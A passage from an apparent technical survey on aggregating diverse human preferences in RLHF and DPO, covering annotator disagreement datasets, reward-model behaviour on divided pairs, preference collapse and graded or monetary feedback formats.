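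### Two linked comparisons, or one choice among three

A developer can also link a person's answers to different questions. Put the three loan answers on a line: A (refuse), B (lend a limited sum) and C (lend everything). Suppose half the population gains 2 from each step towards a bigger loan and the other half loses 2, with β = 1. Compare them with a population that doesn't care:

| What people do | Indifferent population | Two opposed camps |
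|---|---|---|
| Compare any one pair | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Compare A with B and B with C: pick the larger loan both times or the smaller both times | 50% | 79% |
| Choose the best of all three: share picking B | 33% | 12% |

Two comparisons from the same person reveal the camps because someone who wants a larger loan in one comparison usually wants one in the other too. The choice among three reveals them because each camp prefers its own end of the line, so few people choose the middle. Neither method requires the developer to know in advance who belongs to which camp.

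For the general case, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 econometric theorem. It assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that people choose by the logistic rule, and that the features vary enough. Under these assumptions, one choice among three options from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of weights. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. Pairwise comparisons can't identify these correlations, but best-of-three choices can, and the paper gives an estimator with guarantees for finite samples.

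Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study linked comparisons. They describe each person by a list of weights on an answer's features and assume that every list has the same overall magnitude. They also assume that the developer can find a pair of answers to test any trade-off between features. Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but it doesn't show how widely utilities vary around that average. Two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of weights. One graded comparison per person, in which people also say whether their preference is strong, can do the same under a stricter condition.

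The result about average utility is compatible with the finding of Siththaranjan and colleagues that comparisons can't identify it, because the two rest on different assumptions. A student who badly needs information about the Pell Grant would choose a poorly written answer that includes it, while a student who finds the information mildly annoying would put up with it for slightly better writing. Comparisons that vary both features therefore show how much each student cares about the grant information relative to style. Assuming that every list of weights has the same length turns these relative priorities into absolute ones, because it rules out people who care more about everything. This is a strong assumption that can't be tested by collecting more comparisons.

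Some developers already collect the information that these methods need. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several answers at once, and a ranking of three answers shows both the labeller's first choice among the three and how the same person compared each pair. Splitting the ranking into anonymous pairs loses that information. A developer could keep it by storing an identifier that links pairs from the same person without revealing who the person was.

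### Knowing the camps doesn't settle what is fair

In the earlier example, B is worth 2 to everyone, and C is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. If the people who prefer C instead valued B at 0.5 and C at 1.5, the gap would still be 1, so they would make exactly the same choices in this comparison. But B would then give the two halves 0.5 and 2, while C would give them 1.5 and 1. Maximising Nash welfare would now select C instead of B, and so would maximising the utility of the worst-off group, which is the aim of the method MaxMin-RLHF.

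People's choices can't show where their utility scales start. From this limit, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under mild conditions, a rule that ranks answers the same way for every set of utilities that fits people's choices must be a weighted sum of those utilities. They take the plain average as the natural choice because any other weighting counts some people more than others. Ge and colleagues can optimise fairer-looking measures only because their model fixes everyone's scale by assumption.

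Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring regret, which is how much a group loses compared with the policy that would suit it best. Adding a constant to a group's utilities doesn't change its regret, because the constant cancels in the comparison. However, regret doesn't single out B in the original example, because the people who prefer C lose one unit if B is chosen, and the others lose one unit if C is chosen. Another option is to maximise average utility while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to do this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, once the developer has estimated each person's preferences.

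A divisive answer can also have a higher average value than a compromise. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups judging summaries. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short. The third values only medium, at 1. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet at β = 1, medium beats each of the others with 50.3% of the vote, so the usual fit gives it the highest score.

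A similar pattern appears in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The responses were treated as options, and utilities were estimated for three political groups. The Borda rule ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. This question was chosen as an illustration. Across 1,519 survey questions, changing how often each option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 and the top option for 136.

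### What a little annotator information buys

Ordinary DPO fits the votes as if everybody shared the population's average utility gap. Shirali and colleagues improve on this with an approximation:

win rate ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gaps

Here σ is the logistic curve and σ″, its second derivative, measures how the curve bends. For the students in the Pell Grant example, with each gap multiplied by β = 5, the average gap between leaving the grant out and including it is −0.5, and the variance is 4. Ignoring the variance gives a predicted win rate of 37.8% for leaving the grant out. Correcting for the variance raises the prediction to 49.3%, and the true figure is 50.0%.

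The researchers prove that a broad class of estimators, which covers most practical learning methods, can't recover the variance from anonymous comparisons. Pairs of labels from the same annotator can supply it, even if the two labels concern different prompts, because a second model can learn how a person's choices on one prompt relate to their choices on another. The developer doesn't need to know the annotator's name, demographic group or type.

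The correction does not resolve the tied vote in the student example. Because σ″ is zero at a gap of zero, an average gap of zero fits a tied vote exactly, whatever the variance, so this pair alone still does not lead the corrected method to favour including the grant. The correction does change the estimated gap when votes are unequal. If the variance is 2, a 60–40 vote implies an average gap of 0.74 instead of 0.41. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle of the range, while the corrected version favoured the two outer positions, which had the highest average utility.

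With much richer data, DPO can aim at average utility exactly. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. If the types' utility gaps are g₁, g₂ and g₃, then

P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = exp(g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

The right-hand side contains the sum of the gaps, which is three times their average, so the unanimous votes determine the average gap but the pooled vote doesn't. Suppose one type prefers A by 5 and two types prefer B by 1.5 each. A has the higher average utility but gets only 45% of the pooled vote, compared with 88% of the unanimous votes.

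This approach wastes almost all the labels. In this example, the three people agree only 3.8% of the time, and they would never agree if each always picked the answer they valued more. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any loss that works directly on the policy's probabilities and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to train directly on preferences therefore has to choose between using the data efficiently and reliably finding the best policy.

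The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on real prompts and answers with three types of simulated judges, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The method raised the trained policy's agreement with average utility from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs, and a reward model's agreement from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, to build the training set, they redrew the three judges' votes on each pair until all three agreed. The comparison therefore leaves out the cost of the discarded votes, which would be the main expense with human annotators. As an alternative that uses all the data, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabelling the comparisons before running DPO.

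### How training enlarges a majority

As the 70–30 loan vote illustrated, stronger optimisation makes the minority's answer rarer even if the reward model represents the vote perfectly. With two answers, the formula for the ideal trained policy simplifies to:

trained odds of A = starting odds of A × (vote odds of A)^λ

If people vote 60–40 for answer A over answer B, the odds in favor of A are 1.5. For a model that starts out giving both answers equally often, the odds of giving A after training are 1.5 raised to the power λ. The model therefore gives A 60% of the time at λ = 1 and 88% of the time at λ = 5, where the odds are 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6.

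There is a good argument for enlarging the majority's share. If each user gets one answer and the model knows nothing about them, always giving A satisfies 60% of users. Copying the split satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, because the model often gives users the answer they didn't want. But some users ask several times or want to see alternatives. With three independent tries, a user who prefers B has a 78% chance of seeing it at least once at λ = 1, but only a 31% chance at λ = 5.

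*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training nearly eliminates minority preferences, and traces the bias to the KL penalty. Setting λ = 1 reproduces the vote only if the starting model is neutral. If the model already gives A 80% of the time, training on a 60–40 vote for A raises that share to 86%.

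One remedy, preference matching, changes the penalty used in training so that the trained policy reproduces the preferences in the reward model. With two answers, the developer can do this by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(score), so a 60–40 split in the reward model's preferences stays 60–40 regardless of the starting model's probabilities. Long texts are harder because staying close to the starting model also keeps the output fluent, and an entropy bonus might reward nonsense. Other methods keep the usual reward and limit how strongly training optimises for it, or sample from several reward models.

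A model that matches the split in annotators' votes also reproduces their mistakes and random choices. If 40% of annotators misread an answer, the model will repeat their mistake 40% of the time. A 60–40 vote for A could also come from 20% who prefer A and 80% who have no preference and choose at random. Always giving A would then suit everyone who has a preference, while matching the split would give B to 40% of users although nobody prefers it. The developer can't tell from the anonymous votes whether training is overriding a minority's preference or removing random choices.

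### Where does variety disappear?

A finished assistant may give less varied answers for reasons unrelated to preference data. For example, instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample answers, might already leave it giving A 90% of the time. If annotators then split evenly, the formula keeps A at 90% for every value of λ, so preference training preserves the narrowness without having caused it.

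Preference training can also widen the range of answers a model gives. If 60% of annotators prefer B to the dominant answer A, training at λ = 5 lowers A's share from 90% to 54%. Stronger training at λ = 10 goes too far and lowers it to 13.5%. The effect on variety therefore depends on the starting model and the votes as well as on λ.

Halpern and colleagues link stronger optimisation to less diverse model answers and cite several studies of this loss, but their survey gives no measurements and doesn't separate the loss by training stage. To measure how much preference training contributes, researchers would have to sample the same model immediately before and after that stage, with the same prompts and sampling settings. They would also have to account for quality, because a model that stops producing broken or irrelevant text will look less varied even if it still expresses every view it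 did before. Finally, they would have to check the range of views within each answer, because a model that always sets out the case for lending and the case for refusing would look repetitive across samples even though every user would see both.

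## How much do real annotators disagree, and what do trained models do with it?

Most preference datasets store one judgement per pair or only the majority's choice, so they can't be used to measure how often people disagree. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had released only the pooled results. Both datasets draw mainly on open-ended requests people had sent to real chatbots.

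In the MultiPref dataset, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Each annotator either rated one answer as slightly or significantly better or called a tie. On 39% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one thought the difference was significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between two answers as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. By the same test, annotators disagreed on 24% of these pairs.

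A stricter test counts only the pairs where some annotators found one answer significantly better and others found the opposite. This reverses the order of the two datasets, with disagreement on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used a looser test, counting any difference between two people's ratings on a five-point scale as disagreement, and found it in 85% of cases. A disagreement rate therefore means little without its definition. Developers may also see less disagreement than there was, because the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

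### Taste, ambiguity, error and values

To find out why people disagreed, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset, drew up a list of causes and tested it on 50 more pairs from each. These are the main causes and how often they occurred:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
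| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. Most of the causes are matters of taste. For example, one person wants a 50-word answer on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, and another wants 350 words. Ambiguous prompts are the next clearest group. A user who writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" might want the model to describe itself as a database or to behave like one. The errors in the table are mistakes in the model's answers that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others.

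Disagreements over values are mostly in the last two rows, and how common they are depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where annotators must decide whether and how a model should refuse. The HelpSteer2 sample had no disagreements of this kind. A developer who collects mostly requests for recipes and explanations will therefore see annotators disagree about length and layout, and could wrongly conclude that they share values.

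Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The researchers assigned the causes of disagreement themselves, and agreed with one another only moderately (kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also didn't analyse repeated judgements from the same person, which Saravanan and colleagues showed are necessary to tell a lasting preference from a passing one.

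### What people ask for in their own words

Values are easier to see when people can write what they want. PRISM, the dataset on which Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO, comes from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, including census-representative samples from Britain and the United States. Only one person judged the answers to each prompt, so the comparisons can't show how often people disagree. But in a survey, participants also imagined instructing an AI model and described in two to five sentences the traits it should have and the content it should avoid, whatever the task.

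Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and every other value in less than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. Two annotators who both care about truth could disagree about a well-sourced, conventional answer. People also disagreed about how human-like a model should be and how strict its guardrails should be. Many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers can't express.

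The average reply was about 40 words long, so these percentages measure what came to mind. The 51% who didn't mention truthfulness presumably don't want to be misled. The replies about guardrails and human-likeness are better evidence of conflict because people asked for opposite things. Sorting the replies also relied partly on judgement. When a second person independently coded a tenth of them, the two coders' kappa was 0.49. The study is strong evidence that people's wishes vary more than a comparison can record. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also claim that RLHF fails to capture those wishes, but they inferred this without training or testing a reward model.

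### Are the answers different enough?

Annotators can disagree about values only if the answers they compare express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three to represent the two ends of a value scale and a balanced position between them. They concentrated on two scales, one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

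People's choices varied widely within each country but little between countries. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, the models' answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends of the scales, which matched only 41% of the participants' scores.

That 41% probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, because a fourth answer would have unbalanced the set. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, and it usually leaned the same way as the other models' answers, so the analysis omits many cases in which people were content with what models already write. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues put these cases back, the scores shifted towards self-expression, although a substantial share of people in every country still leaned towards security.

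The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two scales. If they were evenly divided, a typical American's score on each scale is based on about three choices. Scores based on so few choices would vary widely even if everyone had the same tendencies and chose partly at random. Each model's score averages over all the prompts. Some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models therefore comes from how the researchers calculated the scores.

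Their finding about the answers themselves is firmer. When a model generated four answers to a prompt independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, averaged across models, and at least one emphasised security in 30%. Asking for four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

The variety of answers annotators choose from affects what a model can learn from their choices. In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o play an annotator who always chose the answer closest to a particular value, then fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. When the choices were among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value barely more often than the original model did. When the answers were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.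 A low disagreement rate can therefore mean either that people agree or that the answers were too similar for them to disagree.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement on a single prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers can also link one person's choices across prompts and look for groups with opposing preferences. Annotators explained their choice in their own words for 44% of the comparisons.

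### Several acceptable answers

Someone who picks one answer may also find another acceptable. To measure this, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, without choosing between them. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority.

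The paper's example is the year of Malaysia's independence. A person might answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A forced choice would mark one answer as preferred and the other as rejected, even if most annotators thought both were reasonable.

Chua and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that different cultural and historical perspectives make different answers valid. The 79% figure doesn't establish this, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of the prompts would have had several majority-accepted answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of differing perspectives, but 20 people are too few to do more than illustrate the point.

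The same caution applies to the study's comparison with a single-winner rule. When the researchers kept only the most accepted answer to each prompt, the answer in position A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times, although B had the most acceptances overall. Ties probably explain much of this. If all three answers were equally acceptable and every tie went to the earlier letter, A would win about 56 times, B 31 and C 19.

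The study shows that a vote can make a disagreement look more serious than it is, because the result is the same whether or not the losing side finds the winning answer acceptable.

### Do reward models notice a divided pair?

In the ideal case, a reward model trained on every vote gives the two responses in a pair closer scores when annotators are divided than when they clearly prefer one. To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, some on majority labels and some on every annotator's label, and scored 500 new pairs from each dataset.

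One way to read their results is as the chance that a sharply divided pair has a smaller gap in score than a pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 46% | 48% |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 44% | 49% |
| Predicts a mean and a spread for each answer | 62% | 58% |

The standard models did slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 49% and 40% on MultiPref. Training a language model with such reward models would therefore push it towards the higher-scoring answer about as hard when annotators disagreed as when they clearly agreed.

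Keeping every label made the model less confident overall without helping it identify the pairs that divided annotators. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, its average predicted chance that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer fell from 79% to 67%. The model was far from the ideal case because it had only a few votes per pair and had to generalise to pairs it had never seen. It applied the preferences it had learned, such as a liking for detail, even to pairs where people disagreed about detail.

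The model in the last row of the table assigns each answer a range of possible scores, and learns from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences. It picked the answers people preferred about as accurately as the standard models did. Another model, which predicted how many annotators would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% accuracy on HelpSteer2. The text of an answer evidently contains some clues about whether people will disagree about it, but even this model was often wrong.

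AI judges, language models that developers use to compare answers, can have the same weakness. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 74% of the pairs where they were divided. It picked a winner in only 43% of the pairs that most annotators had called ties, so it could recognise similar answers but not answers that divided annotators. The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where the corresponding figures were 65%, 57% and 52%.

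Developers can also train on the share of votes each answer received, known as a soft label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes soft labels for four datasets, counting a tie as half a vote for each answer. These labels preserve the size of a majority, but a 50% label can mean either that voters were indifferent or that they were divided. The votes in one of the four datasets come from ten reward models, so they don't measure human disagreement.

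### A minority view or a mistake?

Outside preference training, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared majority labels with soft labels on HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. For 43% of the test posts on which they disagreed, all three found the post objectionable but differed on whether it was hate speech or merely offensive.

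The researchers trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they were divided. Training on soft labels instead made no significant difference. A third version, which learned a separate prediction for each of 106 annotators and averaged them, performed similarly, with 83% accuracy on agreed posts and 55% on divided ones.

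The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of a poor classifier than it seems, because a two-to-one vote is an unreliable standard. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When a panel of three splits over this post, the majority chooses "hateful" only 60% of the time. A classifier that always gave the majority label among all annotators would therefore match the panel's majority on just 60% of such splits, close to the 58% the researchers found.

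A clearer problem is that training on the majority's choice made the classifier too confident about contested posts. When this version was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 71%. This fell to 65% with soft labels and 50% with separate annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that reward models may behave similarly, but present this as a hypothesis because they tested only BERT classifiers on one dataset.

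Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and those who disagreed about a borderline post often highlighted the same ones. On average, their highlights overlapped as much as those of annotators who had chosen the same label. This makes it unlikely that most of the annotators who disagreed had carelessly misread the post, although a person's idea of where offence becomes hatred might still change from day to day.

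Three votes on a single post can't show whether annotators split because someone made a mistake or because they hold different views. If everyone held the same view but gave the wrong label 10% of the time, 27% of panels would split, the same share as if 10% of people firmly held another view and nobody made mistakes. A larger panel helps when the minority is large. With a 10% error rate, mistakes alone would produce four or more dissenters among ten annotators only about 1% of the time. But if the error rate is unknown, even a large panel in which each person votes once can't show how much of the split comes from mistakes.

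### Whose ratings, and in what form?

Ali and colleagues measured disagreement and also trained models using different ways of handling it. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They took the 1,761 answers from a model without safety training so that some would be objectionable. In the paper's regression, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

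The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models on different subsets of the ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. The model trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than the one trained on men's. For emotional awareness, the model trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than the one trained on conservatives', and the model trained on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than the one trained on Black participants'. The paper treats 0.05 as five percentage points, so these effects are modest. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so a model trained on one group's ratings doesn't represent a shared group opinion.

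The treatment of disagreement had larger effects:

| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Having more data may also explain the result, since keeping every rating provides about three ratings per answer. Requiring complete agreement leaves only about 260 of the 1,761 answers, which may be why that method did so badly.

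Averaging the ratings leaves one label per answer, as choosing one person's rating does, yet it reduced toxicity far more and did almost as well as keeping every rating. The amount of data therefore can't account for all the differences. But an average also hides who disagreed and by how much, so its success doesn't show that a model must be trained on the disagreement itself. Averaging may have worked because it cancels random errors and, unlike a majority vote, lets one person's strong objection change the label.

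The rating format mattered less. The reduction in toxicity fell from 0.242 to 0.225 when the researchers converted the five-point ratings to three points, and to 0.198 when they converted them to two. However, the two-point version also had less data, because they discarded every neutral rating to make it.

The trade-off with safety appeared when training combined two goals. Training for low toxicity alone reduced the toxicity score by 0.243, but training for low toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced it by only 0.159, about a third less. The combined training didn't significantly improve emotional awareness over training for either goal alone. The algorithm mattered even more. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, the combined training reduced the toxicity score by only 0.020.

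Ali and colleagues argue that including more perspectives improves safety rather than competing with it. Their results on keeping every rating fit this view, but their finding that feedback from men led to more toxic answers, by the study's measure, does not. The study measured toxicity with GPT-4o-mini, whose scores agreed with expert judgements 85% of the time. But when men and women disagree about what is toxic, a single scorer can't represent both views, so its scores favour one of them.

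### Can a model match a whole population?

A model could also reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. The earliest studies of this kind are now mainly of historical interest, since the models of that period are obsolete. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues turned Pew Research Center polls into a test called OpinionQA and found that fine-tuned models leaned left. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how best to collect and use feedback on subjective values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues point to later evidence that a model's survey answers often don't match the values in its ordinary writing.

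Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model on OpinionQA instead of only testing one. For each of 1,506 questions, the dataset gives the share of Americans who chose each option. Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to give each option a probability equal to that share. He measured the remaining error with the Wasserstein distance, which increases with the amount of misplaced probability and with how far it is from the right options.

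Training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen, so what it learned carried over to new questions of the same kind. Jo also trained models on one topic at a time and tested them on seven others. The match improved for nearly every combination of topics, and most for related ones. For example, training on questions about politics or Covid-19 helped with questions about trust in institutions.

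Some of this improvement may have little to do with learning people's opinions. Jo found that adjusting the model's temperature, a single setting that controls how spread out all its answers are, reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17. That is more than half the improvement that training achieved on new questions. If training on questions about religion teaches a model to spread its answers more evenly, the model will also do better on questions about technology, even if it has learned nothing about how views on the two topics are related.

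The benefits also seem limited to multiple-choice questions. When Jo asked the trained model open-ended questions, including what it thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, he saw no clear difference from the original model's replies. The trained model also scored worse than the original on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people respond to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read". The match with people's answers improved less on new questions than on the training questions. The training also raised the model's general knowledge scores, but it made the model break off about a third of its short stories too early and tell jokes without their punchlines. The study checked the writing informally and used one small model, so larger models may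 behave differently. It also trained the model directly on known answer percentages, which developers don't have for most prompts.

### Label format or annotators?

These datasets can't show whether comparisons or ratings capture disagreement better. The disagreement rate was 39% in MultiPref, where people compared answers side by side, and 24% in HelpSteer2, where they scored each answer separately. But the datasets also differed in their annotators, prompts, answers and number of people per pair, and any of these could explain the gap.

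Ali and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the rating format, because their five-point, three-point and two-point labels all came from the same people. But those people used only the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their ratings afterwards. Someone choosing between two labels might answer differently from someone whose "slightly toxic" is later converted to "toxic". The annotators also never compared two answers, so the study can't show what is lost when people rank answers instead of rating them.

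None of these studies tested the ranking format directly, so they can't show how much of the disagreement lost in training is due to the format and how much to the choice of annotators, prompts and answers. In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people from one pool to either compare or rate the same answers, train the same model on equal amounts of each kind of label, and ask a fresh sample of the population to judge the results.

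## Does asking how strongly people prefer an answer solve the problem?

A student who badly needs to hear about the Pell Grant casts one vote, the same as a student who finds the information mildly annoying. A developer could instead ask both students how strongly they feel, or estimate it from how they choose. There are several ways to do this:

| Method | What it measures | How training can use it |
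|---|---|---|
| Graded label, such as "slightly better" | Strength in a few steps of unknown size | As a fraction of a vote, or as a minimum gap between scores |
| Rating for each answer | Quality on the annotator's own scale | As a target for each score |
| Slider between two answers | Strength on a fine scale with fixed ends | As a fraction of a vote, or as a target for the gap |
| Willingness to pay | Value of the better answer, in money | As a target for the gap |
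| Response time | How easy the choice was | Together with the choice, to estimate the gap |

Many developers already collect graded labels but use little of the detail. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, describe how Meta's Llama 3 team offered annotators four strengths, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. Meta's earlier Llama 2 team used the grades more fully by putting a margin, m, into the loss:

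log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)))

Stronger preferences were given a larger margin, which pushed the scores of the two answers further apart. The team still had to decide how large to make the margin for each grade.

With a slider, the developer doesn't have to assign a number to each word. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) cites 2021 work by Nils Wilde and colleagues, who estimated people's goals more accurately from nearly continuous feedback than from binary choices. But a slider has ends, so a person with a lot at stake may mark the same point as a person with ten times as much.

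Response time requires no extra question. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The model produces the same logistic curve as Bradley–Terry, and it also predicts that

(share choosing A − share choosing B) / average time

is proportional to the utility gap. This helps most when choices are nearly certain. Doubling a large gap barely changes how often someone picks the better answer, but it roughly halves the time they take. The constant of proportionality depends on how cautious each person is, however, and an annotator who compares two long answers spends most of the time reading them.

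### What is "slightly better" worth?

Liu and colleagues keep every graded label by converting it into a fraction of a vote, z. "Better" counts as 1, "slightly better" as 0.75, a tie as 0.5, "slightly worse" as 0.25 and "worse" as 0. The loss for a pair of answers is

−z × log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − z) × log P(B preferred to A)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability. If z is always 1 or 0, this is the usual loss.

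Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This asks annotators to guess a win rate, not to report how strongly they prefer the answer themselves. A lower-income student who followed this instruction and knew that most customers were well off would label the answer that leaves out the grant "slightly better", and her own preference would be missing from the data.

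The proposal relies on annotators' guesses being right on average. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. If annotators are equally good at guessing win rates, the labels have the same average whether the scale has two points or five, so both scales lead to the same reward model with unlimited data. The finer scale helps by reducing noise. When 80% of people prefer A, single votes of 1 or 0 have a variance of 0.16. Labels that are 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40% have the same average, 0.8, but a variance of only 0.06.

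To test this, the researchers trained two small reward models on labels they simulated from a much larger model's scores. Five-point labels raised accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons, from 77% to 81% for one model and from 82% to 86% for the other. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, accuracy rose by less than half a point. Because the labels were simulated, the experiment shows what finer labels could achieve if people used them exactly as the theory assumes.

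The results for ties were less clear. Replacing a quarter of the training pairs with ties made both models' predicted win rates far more accurate, because ties discourage extreme scores. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by about one point, but accuracy on RewardBench did not consistently improve as the proportion of ties increased. When every training pair was a tie, the models learned nothing useful.

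Suppose the students ignore the instruction and report how strongly they themselves feel. The 80% who are well off label leaving the grant out "slightly better", and the other 20% label it "worse". If the developer counts "slightly better" as 0.75 and "worse" as 0, the average label is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. This is above 0.5, so training still favours leaving the grant out. If the developer counts "slightly better" as 0.6 instead, the average is 0.48 and training favours including it. The result changes when "slightly better" counts as 0.625, and the developer can't tell from the labels which value is right.

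### Asking people what they would pay

Money gives the steps a definite size, since $9 is nine times as much as $1. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would spend to get the better of two answers. At any higher price, they should prefer to keep the money and accept the worse answer. The reward model then minimises

(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − payment)²

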